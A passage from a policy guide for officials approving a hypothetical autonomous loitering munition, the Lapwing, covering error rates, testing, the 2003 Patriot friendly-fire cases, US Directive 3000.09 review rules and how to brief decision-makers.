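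The table is a simplification. A circling munition sees the same vehicle from several angles and may correct itself. Commanders also send weapons where they expect the enemy, which raises the share of vehicles there that are military, perhaps a great deal. This second point is the strongest objection to the table, but it makes the Lapwing's safety depend partly on the quality of the intelligence. If the enemy column has left before the munition arrives, every attack will be wrong. In that situation, a Lapwing that passes over 100 civilian vehicles has about a 63 per cent chance of attacking one, assuming its mistakes are independent.

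A longer flight or a larger area brings more vehicles into the camera's view, so there are more chances for a false alarm. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), prepared for the US Navy's research office, lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. One group of questions concerns whether a mission's length and area invalidate the pre-mission risk assessment. A Lapwing that passed its trials in 20-minute flights needs a new risk calculation before a unit lets it circle for two hours.

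### One fault in 500 munitions

Suppose next that the army launches 500 Lapwings in a week and that each has a 1 per cent chance of a software fault that sends it at the wrong vehicle. If the faults are unrelated, there would be five wrong engagements on average. There would be more than 12 in only about one such week in 500, and a week in which all 500 went wrong would practically never happen.

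Suppose instead that the 500 munitions share a hidden weakness, perhaps to low winter sun on snow, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting the conditions that trigger it. The average is still five wrong engagements (1 per cent of 500), but 99 times in 100 there are none, and the other time there are 500.

A weapon that hits about five civilian vehicles in every major battle has the same average as one that has a 1 per cent chance of hitting 500 and otherwise hits none. A minister who would accept the first weapon may well refuse the second, but could not tell them apart from a report that gives only the average.

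Flight trials are also bad at finding faults that all the weapons share. If there was no snow on the range, a fault that appears only in snow would not show up in any of the 300 flights. For that fault, the flights amount to a single trial, and another 300 in the same desert would add nothing. Testers have to look for triggers deliberately, by varying the light, the weather and the vehicles until the weapon fails. Troops can also limit the damage by launching in small batches and checking what each batch hit, provided they have another way to see the target area.

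Real fleets fall somewhere between the two cases. Lapwings approach from different directions and see different vehicles, so a weakness they all share might affect only 40 of them. A useful briefing includes the average result, a bad case, and how much of the risk the munitions share.

### Beyond the conditions tested

These calculations assume that combat conditions will resemble test conditions. The Department of Defense lists what can differ for an autonomous system: weather, sun angle, vegetation, buildings, snow, ground colour, pedestrians, wildlife, other vehicles, friendly forces and enemy actions. Together, these could easily produce billions or trillions of different situations. Testers of older weapons also faced varied conditions, but they could use physics to calculate how a weapon would perform between the points they had measured. There may be no such physical model for a machine-learning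 component, so good results at noon and at dusk don't guarantee a good result at four in the afternoon.

A move from desert to town is the obvious example. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on service as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to describe a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians who move unpredictably. On such a street, walls and wreckage would probably raise the Lapwing's false-alarm rate, and the civilian traffic would lower the military share. Ramos also argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat. No test report could settle so general a claim, but the approver can use the report to check whether anybody has flown the Lapwing over a street.

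Error rates describe situations that arise by chance, but an enemy can choose the situations the software faces. If one paint pattern in 10,000 fools the software, 300 random trials will almost certainly miss it. An enemy that finds the pattern can put it on every truck. Even deception that only hides military vehicles can endanger civilians. In the example with 2 per cent military traffic, suppose camouflage cuts detection from 95 per cent to 20 per cent. The Lapwings would then make 40 correct attacks and the same 98 wrong ones, so the share of attacks that are wrong would rise from 34 per cent to 71 per cent. Each munition that fails to recognise a disguised truck keeps searching among the civilian vehicles.

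Software updates can make old results obsolete without visibly changing the weapon. When engineers retrain a classifier on new pictures, it may misidentify vehicles it used to identify correctly. The Department of Defense warns testers that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and tells them to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit its hardware. The 300 clean flights are therefore evidence about only one version of the software on one type of processor. Repeating the old trials on the new version recovers some of the evidence, and an approver can make this retesting a condition of approval.

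Conditions in the field can also change while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift. If the enemy started moving ammunition in civilian pickups, for instance, the Lapwing's recall would fall. Its developers might be tempted to retrain it to classify pickups as military, which would ruin its precision in any farming district.

### Developmental and operational tests

A weapon goes through two main kinds of test, and results from one are a poor substitute for results from the other.

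Developmental testing checks whether the weapon works as its designers intended, while they can still change it. The contractor and government engineers test components first and then the whole weapon, usually in controlled conditions. Both the guidebook on autonomous systems and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cover this stage. The Lapwing's picture trial is developmental, and so are its 300 flights if the company's engineers set up the scenes and launched the munitions.

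Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do the job with the weapon in conditions close to war. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires that the weapon tested be representative of the one the forces will receive, and that trained operators use it in the full range of natural conditions and against realistic threats. For the Lapwing, this means soldiers marking the search area after a night without sleep, with jammers on and farm traffic on the road. The munition might classify every vehicle correctly and still attack the wrong one because a tired corporal drew the area around the wrong village. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

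The Department of Defense wants operational testers to reuse data from developmental tests where they can. This saves time and munitions, and it's reasonable if the testers check the data first. They must have a formal process for deciding which data qualify, including whether later changes to hardware or software have invalidated results they had already accepted. An approver who sees a combined total, say 1,200 successful trials, should ask how many involved ordinary troops and the current software.

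*DoD Manual 5000.101* adds detailed requirements for AI-enabled weapons. One of the most valuable is that testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike anything in the training data. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share an ordinary test set with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. If the shared set were the only test, the developers could tune the software to pass it, perhaps without meaning to, much as pupils do well in an exam when they have already practised on the questions.

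The Department of Defense also requires tests against an enemy's attempts to fool the software, tamper with its data or extract information from it. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. Programme managers must define what will trigger more testing after fielding, and testers must help provide ways to detect drift and return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

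The manual has two gaps that an approver should know about. It gives no highest acceptable error rate and no minimum number of trials, so a programme can comply with it fully and still leave the approver with the 1 per cent limit from 300 flights. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, on the ground that test procedures for them are not yet mature. If the Lapwing's engineers used reinforcement learning to teach it how to search an area, the manual would not cover that behaviour.

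The manual took effect in December 2024. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it and showed no amendment or successor. But a strategy that the Pentagon released in January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The manual is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, and an approver can't assume that the Lapwing went through every test it contains.

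The Pentagon may also rely more on evidence from the field. The leaders of Project Agincourt, its effort to speed up autonomous warfare, wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems it expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test and can expose problems that no range would, but mistakes are hard to count there. Troops have good reason to confirm that a Lapwing destroyed an enemy truck, but they may never learn that another one hit a farmer's lorry 30 kilometres behind the front. Combat also reveals a high error rate only after people have died from it.

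### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

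Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that one aircraft was American and the other British. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes how the American aircraft, a Navy F/A-18, was lost. On 2 April 2003 two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. A radar plane was tracking both and reporting them as friendly. A Patriot battalion near Karbala was also tracking them but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the radar plane's. Patriot's software then classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battalion was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode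 without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot.

Real targets were especially rare in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. The units also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft. That is about one error per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test report, but it means that about 18 per cent of the 11 targets engaged were friendly. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shooting.

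Testers could not have measured that probability beforehand with flight trials. To show an error rate below one in 20,000 sorties, they would have needed about 60,000 sorties without an error, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war.

Under a system called Mode IV, friendly aircraft carried a device that answered a coded radio query from air defence units. The board found that Mode IV performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown this. Its members said they were still puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support to be properly repaired. Nobody could have measured the final error rate, but anyone who read the exercise reports could have known that one of the main safeguards against shooting friendly aircraft was unreliable. An approver facing a similar file would learn more from asking which safeguards had failed in exercises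 than from asking for a better estimate of the overall rate.

The way crews operated Patriot made the faulty safeguard more dangerous. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, because people could not keep up. But Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so the automatic mode was poorly suited to the conditions. Poor data links also often left a battery with little information beyond its own radar.

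The board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more information between air defence units and giving operators more control. CNA's account suggests that more control would not be enough alone. It helps an operator who has a reason to doubt the machine and the time to check. A person did make a decision before the missile was launched at the F/A-18, but made it in seconds and without looking at the information that might have prevented it.

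People also make this kind of mistake without software. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the high-intensity phase of the 2003 war, often because friendly troops were misidentified. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human error doesn't excuse the Patriot shootings, but a system's error rate is hard to judge without a human rate to compare it with. If trained crews looking at the same pictures mistook 3 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, the Lapwing's 1 per cent would look better, although the crews would probably not all misidentify the same vehicles.

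### Questions for the testers

An approver can put these questions to the people who ran the trials, preferably with the programme manager out of the room.

1. **How many different situations did you test, and how many wrong engagements in the whole purchase would your results still allow?** The answer should be a number of vehicles. If the testers give a percentage, the approver can multiply it out in front of them.
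2. **What share of the vehicles in your trials was military, and what share do we expect where we will use the weapon?** The approver should then ask what proportion of attacks would be wrong at the expected share, and at a tenth of it in case the intelligence is poor.
3. **What could make many of these weapons fail on the same day?** If the testers name nothing, they may not have looked. A good answer includes how many munitions a unit would launch before anybody noticed.
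4. **Who tried to fool it, for how long, and what worked?** A team with six weeks and a paint shop provides better evidence than one that had an afternoon.
5. **Did you test the version that the troops will receive?** This covers the software, any later compression of it and the processor it runs on.
6. **Which results came from ordinary troops in realistic conditions, and which required tests did somebody waive?** The Pentagon's operational test office should be able to answer this for the programmes it oversees, though how well it can do so depends on its independence and budget.
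7. **Which problems have you already seen and not fixed?** In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally, KJZZ reports. That can be a good sign, since it shows that somebody looked. The approver needs to know what happened next.
8. **How often do trained people, or the weapons we use now, make the same mistake in the same trial?** If nobody has measured this, the approver can ask for it before deciding, because running the same pictures past a few dozen soldiers costs very little.

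## The formal review before a weapon is fielded

Three senior officials must all approve a weapon like the Lapwing before American troops can receive it. The rules for this review are in Directive 3000.09, and the January 2023 version still applies.

### Which weapons need the review

The directive applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not their force is lethal. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Within that scope, the Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

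1. weapons with only semi-autonomous modes
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against objects that arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to handle
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
4. weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by stopping an engine with radio waves

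The directive calls objects "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary, counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, although they often have people inside. A system like Patriot, defending a base while an operator watches, would therefore probably be exempt, even though Patriot units killed three aircrew by mistake in 2003. Exempt weapons skip only the three senior approvals. They still go through ordinary procurement and must meet the directive's testing rules.

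Each exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so somebody has to state that intention. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out that the old procurement process never required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Programmes now have to explain in writing why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An approver who is told that a weapon is exempt can ask to see that explanation.

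### The Lapwing on the flow chart

The department condenses these rules into a one-page flow chart with four questions. A weapon goes to senior review if the answer to all four is no. Otherwise, it goes through ordinary procurement.

**Does an earlier senior review cover the weapon, or will troops use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?** Neither applies, because the Lapwing is new and one of its two modes is autonomous.

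**Is it a supervised weapon that defends people against fast or massed attacks by objects?** No, because the Lapwing searches for trucks. It also doesn't meet the department's definition of "operator-supervised", which requires operators to be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They can't do that when jamming has cut the link.

**Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles?** No, for the same reasons.

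**Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects?** No. It carries a warhead.

The Lapwing therefore needs senior review, but small changes to the plan could remove that requirement. If the army bought it with only the confirmation mode, none of the three officials would have to approve it. Adding the autonomous mode later would require the review, and commanders may not add it on their own authority. It is less clear whether a Lapwing delivered with the autonomous mode installed but switched off would need review. The exemption covers weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, and a lawyer could argue that nobody intends to use a disabled mode. If that argument succeeded, changing a software setting would be enough to turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review.

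The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be stretched in a different way. For bases and crewed ships, the exemption covers only "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but Scharre noticed that this limit is missing for uncrewed vehicles. Suppose the army promised never to use Lapwings without a working link, and said it would use them to protect convoys of driverless supply trucks by attacking military vehicles nearby. A reviewer could object that attacking vehicles several kilometres from a convoy isn't defence, but the directive sets no distance.

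### What the officials must verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both approvals. The research under secretary joins them for the approval before formal development, and the acquisition under secretary joins them for the one before fielding.

For the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the department commits to full engineering work. For others it starts after the preliminary design review. The wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made, perhaps from an ally's manufacturer, would need only the approval before fielding. The approvers could then not change the design while changes are cheap.

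The officials must verify seven things at each point.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, tactics and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate finding |
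| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
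| Training | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it |
| Controls | No separate finding | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI policy | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and its responsible AI plan | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

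Under the time-and-area requirement, a Lapwing that reaches the edge of its search area without finding a target must end its search or request input from its operator. If jamming prevents the request, it must end its search. The approvers should therefore reject a design that lets it keep searching in the next valley. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

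That requirement and the one about non-targets are missing from the fielding list. The omission may not matter much for time and area, because the directive's general policy separately calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" in those limits. It is more worrying for the risk to non-targets, such as the farmer's lorry. Good evidence about that risk exists only after the tests, when the approvers no longer have to make a specific finding on it, though they can still ask for one.

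The directive also requires the officials to verify that the tests assess the Lapwing's performance, but it doesn't set a score that the weapon must reach. The research under secretary oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre hoped would help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be. But the department's December 2024 testing manual still contains no maximum error rate. Unless the research office has set a threshold elsewhere, the officials who approve the Lapwing will have to choose one.

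The AI requirement relies on a plan that the department hasn't finished carrying out. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to a Government Accountability Office report described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The same auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, KJZZ reports. Some of those projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. But the directive makes consistency with the plan a condition of senior approval, so a Lapwing team that gave the same answer would have a problem to fix before fielding.

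### Who prepares the file

The army would send its request to the under secretary for policy, who also supervises the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the department created in 2023 to support the approvers. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational testing offices, and from the military staff who serve the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, so the Lapwing's manufacturer cannot be represented.

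The working group can identify problems early and advise a service on whether a weapon needs review, but it doesn't decide anything. It gives this advice only when a service or agency asks, and a programme office that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt has no reason to ask. The written record of the exemption may then be the only way to discover the mistake.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the group member that evaluates the AI in these weapons, may find it harder to object than it did in 2023. It now reports to the research under secretary, according to Military Times. In the review before formal development, its representative might have to criticise a weapon that their boss wants to approve. The approvers can reduce this problem by asking for the office's view in writing before the group agrees on a common recommendation.

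### How one official can refuse

The directive lists the three approvers with "and", so a weapon needs approval from all of them. If the review doesn't end in approval, the flow chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The directive doesn't provide for an appeal, set a deadline for a decision or require reasons for it.

At each point, two of the approvers are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The third, the vice chairman, is a four-star officer. Approval has to be unanimous, so either civilian can stop the Lapwing even if the other two approvers want it, and so can the officer.

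A military veto over two civilians conflicts with civilian control only to a limited extent. The officer can block a weapon but can't approve one alone, and the defence secretary, a civilian, outranks all three approvers and can change the directive. The more practical danger is that each approver relies on the others. The policy chief may assume that the vice chairman has thought about how crews will behave, while the vice chairman assumes that the acquisition chief has read the test report. The directive makes all three responsible for all seven findings, so each should be able to explain the whole case.

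An official may also face consequences for refusing. In November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). They must also report each case to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The instruction doesn't apply to the Lapwing, but it shows what the department's leaders currently worry about. Recording the risks of refusal is reasonable, but the record is fair only if officials document the risks of approval just as carefully.

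### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research and the vice chairman can request a waiver. In the 2012 version, the list of officials who could ask ended in "and", which implied that they had to ask together. The 2023 version uses "or", and Scharre notes that, in theory, a single approver can now request the waiver, which he calls an "escape clause" from the approval process.

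The change makes a refusal easier to override. Suppose the policy chief refuses to approve the Lapwing because nobody has tested it in towns, and a war begins the next month. The vice chairman could go directly to the deputy secretary, whose signature would replace all three approvals. A civilian would still make the decision, but probably in a hurry, and without the two civilians and one officer who would normally have to agree.

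The directive doesn't define urgent military need, and it doesn't require a waiver to have an end date or the weapon to go through the missed review later. The waiver applies only to the senior approvals and the findings behind them. The directive's testing rules, its requirement for a legal review and its standard of appropriate human judgment still apply. A Lapwing fielded under a waiver would therefore still need realistic tests, but no senior official would have to verify that anyone had done them. Congress has taken an interest in the waiver power, and the Institute for Law & AI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the AI provisions of the annual defence act.

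### When a modified weapon must return

A substantially modified weapon needs new approvals before both formal development and fielding. Changes to its algorithms, targets or environment count as substantial modifications, as do a new mission and new countermeasures that the department expects from an enemy. Scharre considers this rule one of the most consequential additions of 2023 because the old text didn't explain which changes mattered.

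Some changes clearly require a new review. If the officials approved the Lapwing for attacking military trucks in open country, a version that also attacks pickups has a new target set, and a version for towns has a new environment. Software updates are harder to judge. Before fielding, the officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. If the engineers then retrain the classifier after a bad strike, they may change the algorithms enough to require a new review. The officials cannot review every retraining without making quick corrections impossible, but if they review none, the troops will gradually end up with a weapon that nobody approved.

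The directive doesn't say who decides whether a difference is substantial, though the working group can advise if asked. The rule about documenting exemptions doesn't clearly cover a decision that an update isn't substantial, so that decision might leave no record. The approvers could avoid the problem by listing in the original approval which updates must come back to them. For the Lapwing, the list might include any change to the vehicle types, any lowering of the attack threshold and any retraining that alters the results on a fixed set of test pictures by more than an agreed amount.

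An enemy can also change the situation while the weapon stays the same. The directive's list includes new countermeasures, but it describes "modified versions" of a weapon. If the enemy starts painting its trucks like delivery vans, it isn't clear that an unmodified Lapwing has to return for review. The services must monitor such changes to see whether the weapon needs more testing, and an approver can ask for the results.

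### Whether any weapon has been through the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes this statement and reports that officials became less open after the 2023 update. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said at a conference that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

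Several things could explain the empty record in 2019. The services may have built only exempt weapons, or avoided autonomous ones because they thought policy banned them, as Horowitz believes some did. They may also have overlooked a weapon that needed review. According to Scharre, the old directive didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask about one. The spokesperson's statement shows that nobody had required a review, but some weapons may still have needed one.

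In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. That could be true even if officials had approved several weapons, since a weapon might be approved only for development, or might select its targets without AI. The Lapwing's approvers would have no published case to compare it with. They can ask the policy office whether it has any classified cases, and what officials refused or changed in them.

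### The dispute over exemptions and waivers

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the 2023 directive showed the department was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the update seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

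The wording gives critics some specific grounds for concern. Under the 2012 rules, an exempt defensive weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected. Scharre explains that this gave them physical control, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 rules also exempt supervised weapons on uncrewed ships, and a gun that guards a base from a distant hill and is linked to it by a network. If such a gun's software and network both fail, nobody may be close enough to shut it down by hand. The new rules also require tests to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, while the older text said "ensure". Scharre considers the new requirement softer. This change is easier to defend, because no realistic number of trials can ensure that a weapon like the Lapwing will never hit the wrong vehicle.

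Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In a later Breaking Defense article, he attributes the timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

Neither side is clearly wrong. The update made the review easier to start and harder to skip by accident, which helps both a service that wants an autonomous weapon and an official who wants to check it. But Horowitz's general answer doesn't address the distant gun or the easier waiver. Under both changes, the three officials must agree in fewer cases, so an approver should not dismiss them as clarifications.

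### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No new version was public by 5 December, but the department may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April.

The memorandum gives few instructions about what the update should contain. The White House wants it to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum doesn't mention the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. Its general policy tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so officials could cite it to justify either shortening the review or keeping it.

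The Lapwing might not count as "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Once jamming has cut the link, nobody can do either. On a strict reading, the second mode would therefore fail this test in the conditions it was designed for. A looser reading would require only that people examine the strikes afterwards and correct the software before the next launch. The updated directive could settle the question, so the Lapwing's approvers should check it when it appears.

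In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that after such an accident, an allied country might stop American forces from using its bases or airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, and had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* about a week after the letter. Horowitz told NOTUS that the update was less of a concern, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. The military had those reasons before the 2003 war too, but it didn't repair Patriot's identification system in time.

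NOTUS also quotes a Pentagon official who wrongly said that Directive 3000.09 requires a "human in the loop," so an approver should read the directive itself rather than rely on the department's summaries. A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, making them harder for the department to change on its own.

The rules will also need to cover the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The 2023 directive tells the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit their weapons for review. The Pentagon wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command developed the Lapwing itself, the weapon would still need the three approvals, but the directive doesn't list the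 command among the organisations that must request them.

The annual reviews that the memorandum requires could change the rules while a weapon is still in development. That can take several years, so the officials might approve the Lapwing's development under one version of the rules and consider its fielding under the third or fourth. The memorandum doesn't specify whether older approvals remain valid when the rules change. An approver can record which version applied and ask for a comparison with the current one when the weapon comes back for the fielding decision.

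### Britain's different trigger

Britain organises its checks around AI rather than autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which it calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Every team that uses or develops AI must carry out an ethics risk assessment, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The ministry's scientists have designed a toolkit that links the level of risk to the person who must take responsibility for it. Each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, UK Defence Journal reports.

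The two countries' rules therefore cover different systems, though both would cover the Lapwing. A program that ranks targets for a human to choose from would need a British ethics assessment but no American senior review. A new drone like Harpy, which finds radars with traditional software, would need the American review but might fall outside Britain's policy on AI.

They also choose the decision-maker differently. In the United States, any weapon that needs senior review goes to the same three offices, whatever its developers think of the risk. In Britain, the level of risk determines who must own it, so the Lapwing's rating will probably determine whether a minister sees it. This spares ministers from reviewing low-risk systems such as office chatbots, but a team that underestimates its own weapon's risk in the first assessment could keep the decision from the person who ought to make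 it. A minister can guard against this by asking to see every weapon that selects its own targets, whatever its rating.

Australia's public guidance is less settled for the units that would use such weapons. An article on The Cove offers five draft procedures to encourage work on official ones, which the army has yet to release through its doctrine process.

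## Preparing and giving the briefing

A leader who first hears of the Lapwing's autonomous mode at the meeting where they must decide whether to approve it will spend much of that meeting learning vocabulary. The officers responsible can avoid this by starting the briefings months earlier. No American rule sets a sequence for briefing leaders on autonomous weapons, but four steps would work in most cases: a written primer, a peacetime session, an exercise and the decision briefing.

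The primer needs only two pages. It explains in plain words what the weapon does and contains no requests, so the leader has no reason to read it defensively.

In the peacetime session, a crew shows the leader the map display and has them mark a search area. A tester then plays footage of 20 vehicles, and the leader guesses which ones the software will attack. The tester then reveals the software's choices. The leader would probably learn more about the classifier from a few wrong guesses than from a slide on neural networks. Ministers change jobs often, so the army has to repeat the session for each new one, and again after a major software update.

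A tabletop exercise puts the people who would decide into a fictional crisis. For example, jamming has cut the link to 40 Lapwings, an enemy column is moving, and the brigade commander wants permission within 15 minutes to launch more in the autonomous mode. The latest report on civilian traffic is six hours old. Halfway through, the participants hear that a minibus is burning. The minister has to take part in person rather than send a deputy, because the exercise is meant to show what the minister wants to know and how much risk they will accept. It may also expose administrative problems, such as a legal adviser without the right clearance.

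The leader should receive the paper, with any dissenting views attached, at least two days before the decision briefing, and at least half the meeting should be free for questions. In a crisis, the whole briefing may be a ten-minute phone call, and the leader will have to rely on what they learned in peacetime.

### What American planning doctrine expects

American officers learn to advise civilians largely through the doctrine for planning operations. This doctrine applies when a leader considers sending the Lapwing abroad as part of a plan, but it doesn't govern the approval of a weapon for fielding. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0) added a requirement that regional and functional commands offer several feasible options to the chairman and the defence secretary. According to NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher,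 planning under that edition is mainly meant to give the president and the secretary options in a crisis and to identify the "best military advice".

Planners also hold in-progress reviews, in which the defence secretary or a senior representative examines a plan while they can still change it. Early reviews deal with assumptions and aims, and later ones with the concept and the detailed plan. A leader who wants such reviews should ask for them. The web page for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as paramount.

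The dialogue often goes badly. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) traces the trouble to different expectations. Civilians want several options quickly and expect to talk them through. Officers learn to wait for precise political guidance, plan in detail, and then present what they think best. *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance* (Friend and Karlin, 2020) quotes a director of the Joint Staff who said in 2015, "We want objectives, they want options." But a president can't choose an objective sensibly before knowing what each option would require and risk.

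The Lapwing would produce the same stalemate. The minister would ask for low risk to civilians, the army would ask how low, and the minister couldn't answer without knowing how many enemy trucks would escape. An early review can resolve this if the army brings two settings of the attack threshold and shows what each would hit and miss. The minister can then choose a range, and the testers can concentrate on that range.

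### What to cover, and in what order

The briefer should first state the decision in one sentence, using a verb for the action the leader would approve, such as "allow" or "extend". The briefer should then explain what happens if the leader does nothing. For example, if the Lapwings' autonomous mode is locked, it stays locked, but if they travel with both modes enabled and nobody has restricted them, the brigade commander makes the choice. Briefers often describe delay as dangerous, so a leader should ask on what date delay starts to matter and what will be lost.

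The briefer should next explain what the weapon does after launch. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a task and decide when and where to use it. That is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but in a briefing, "a human is always in the loop" would make most ministers picture someone checking each target. The briefer should instead state the last thing a person does and describe what happens in the minutes that follow.

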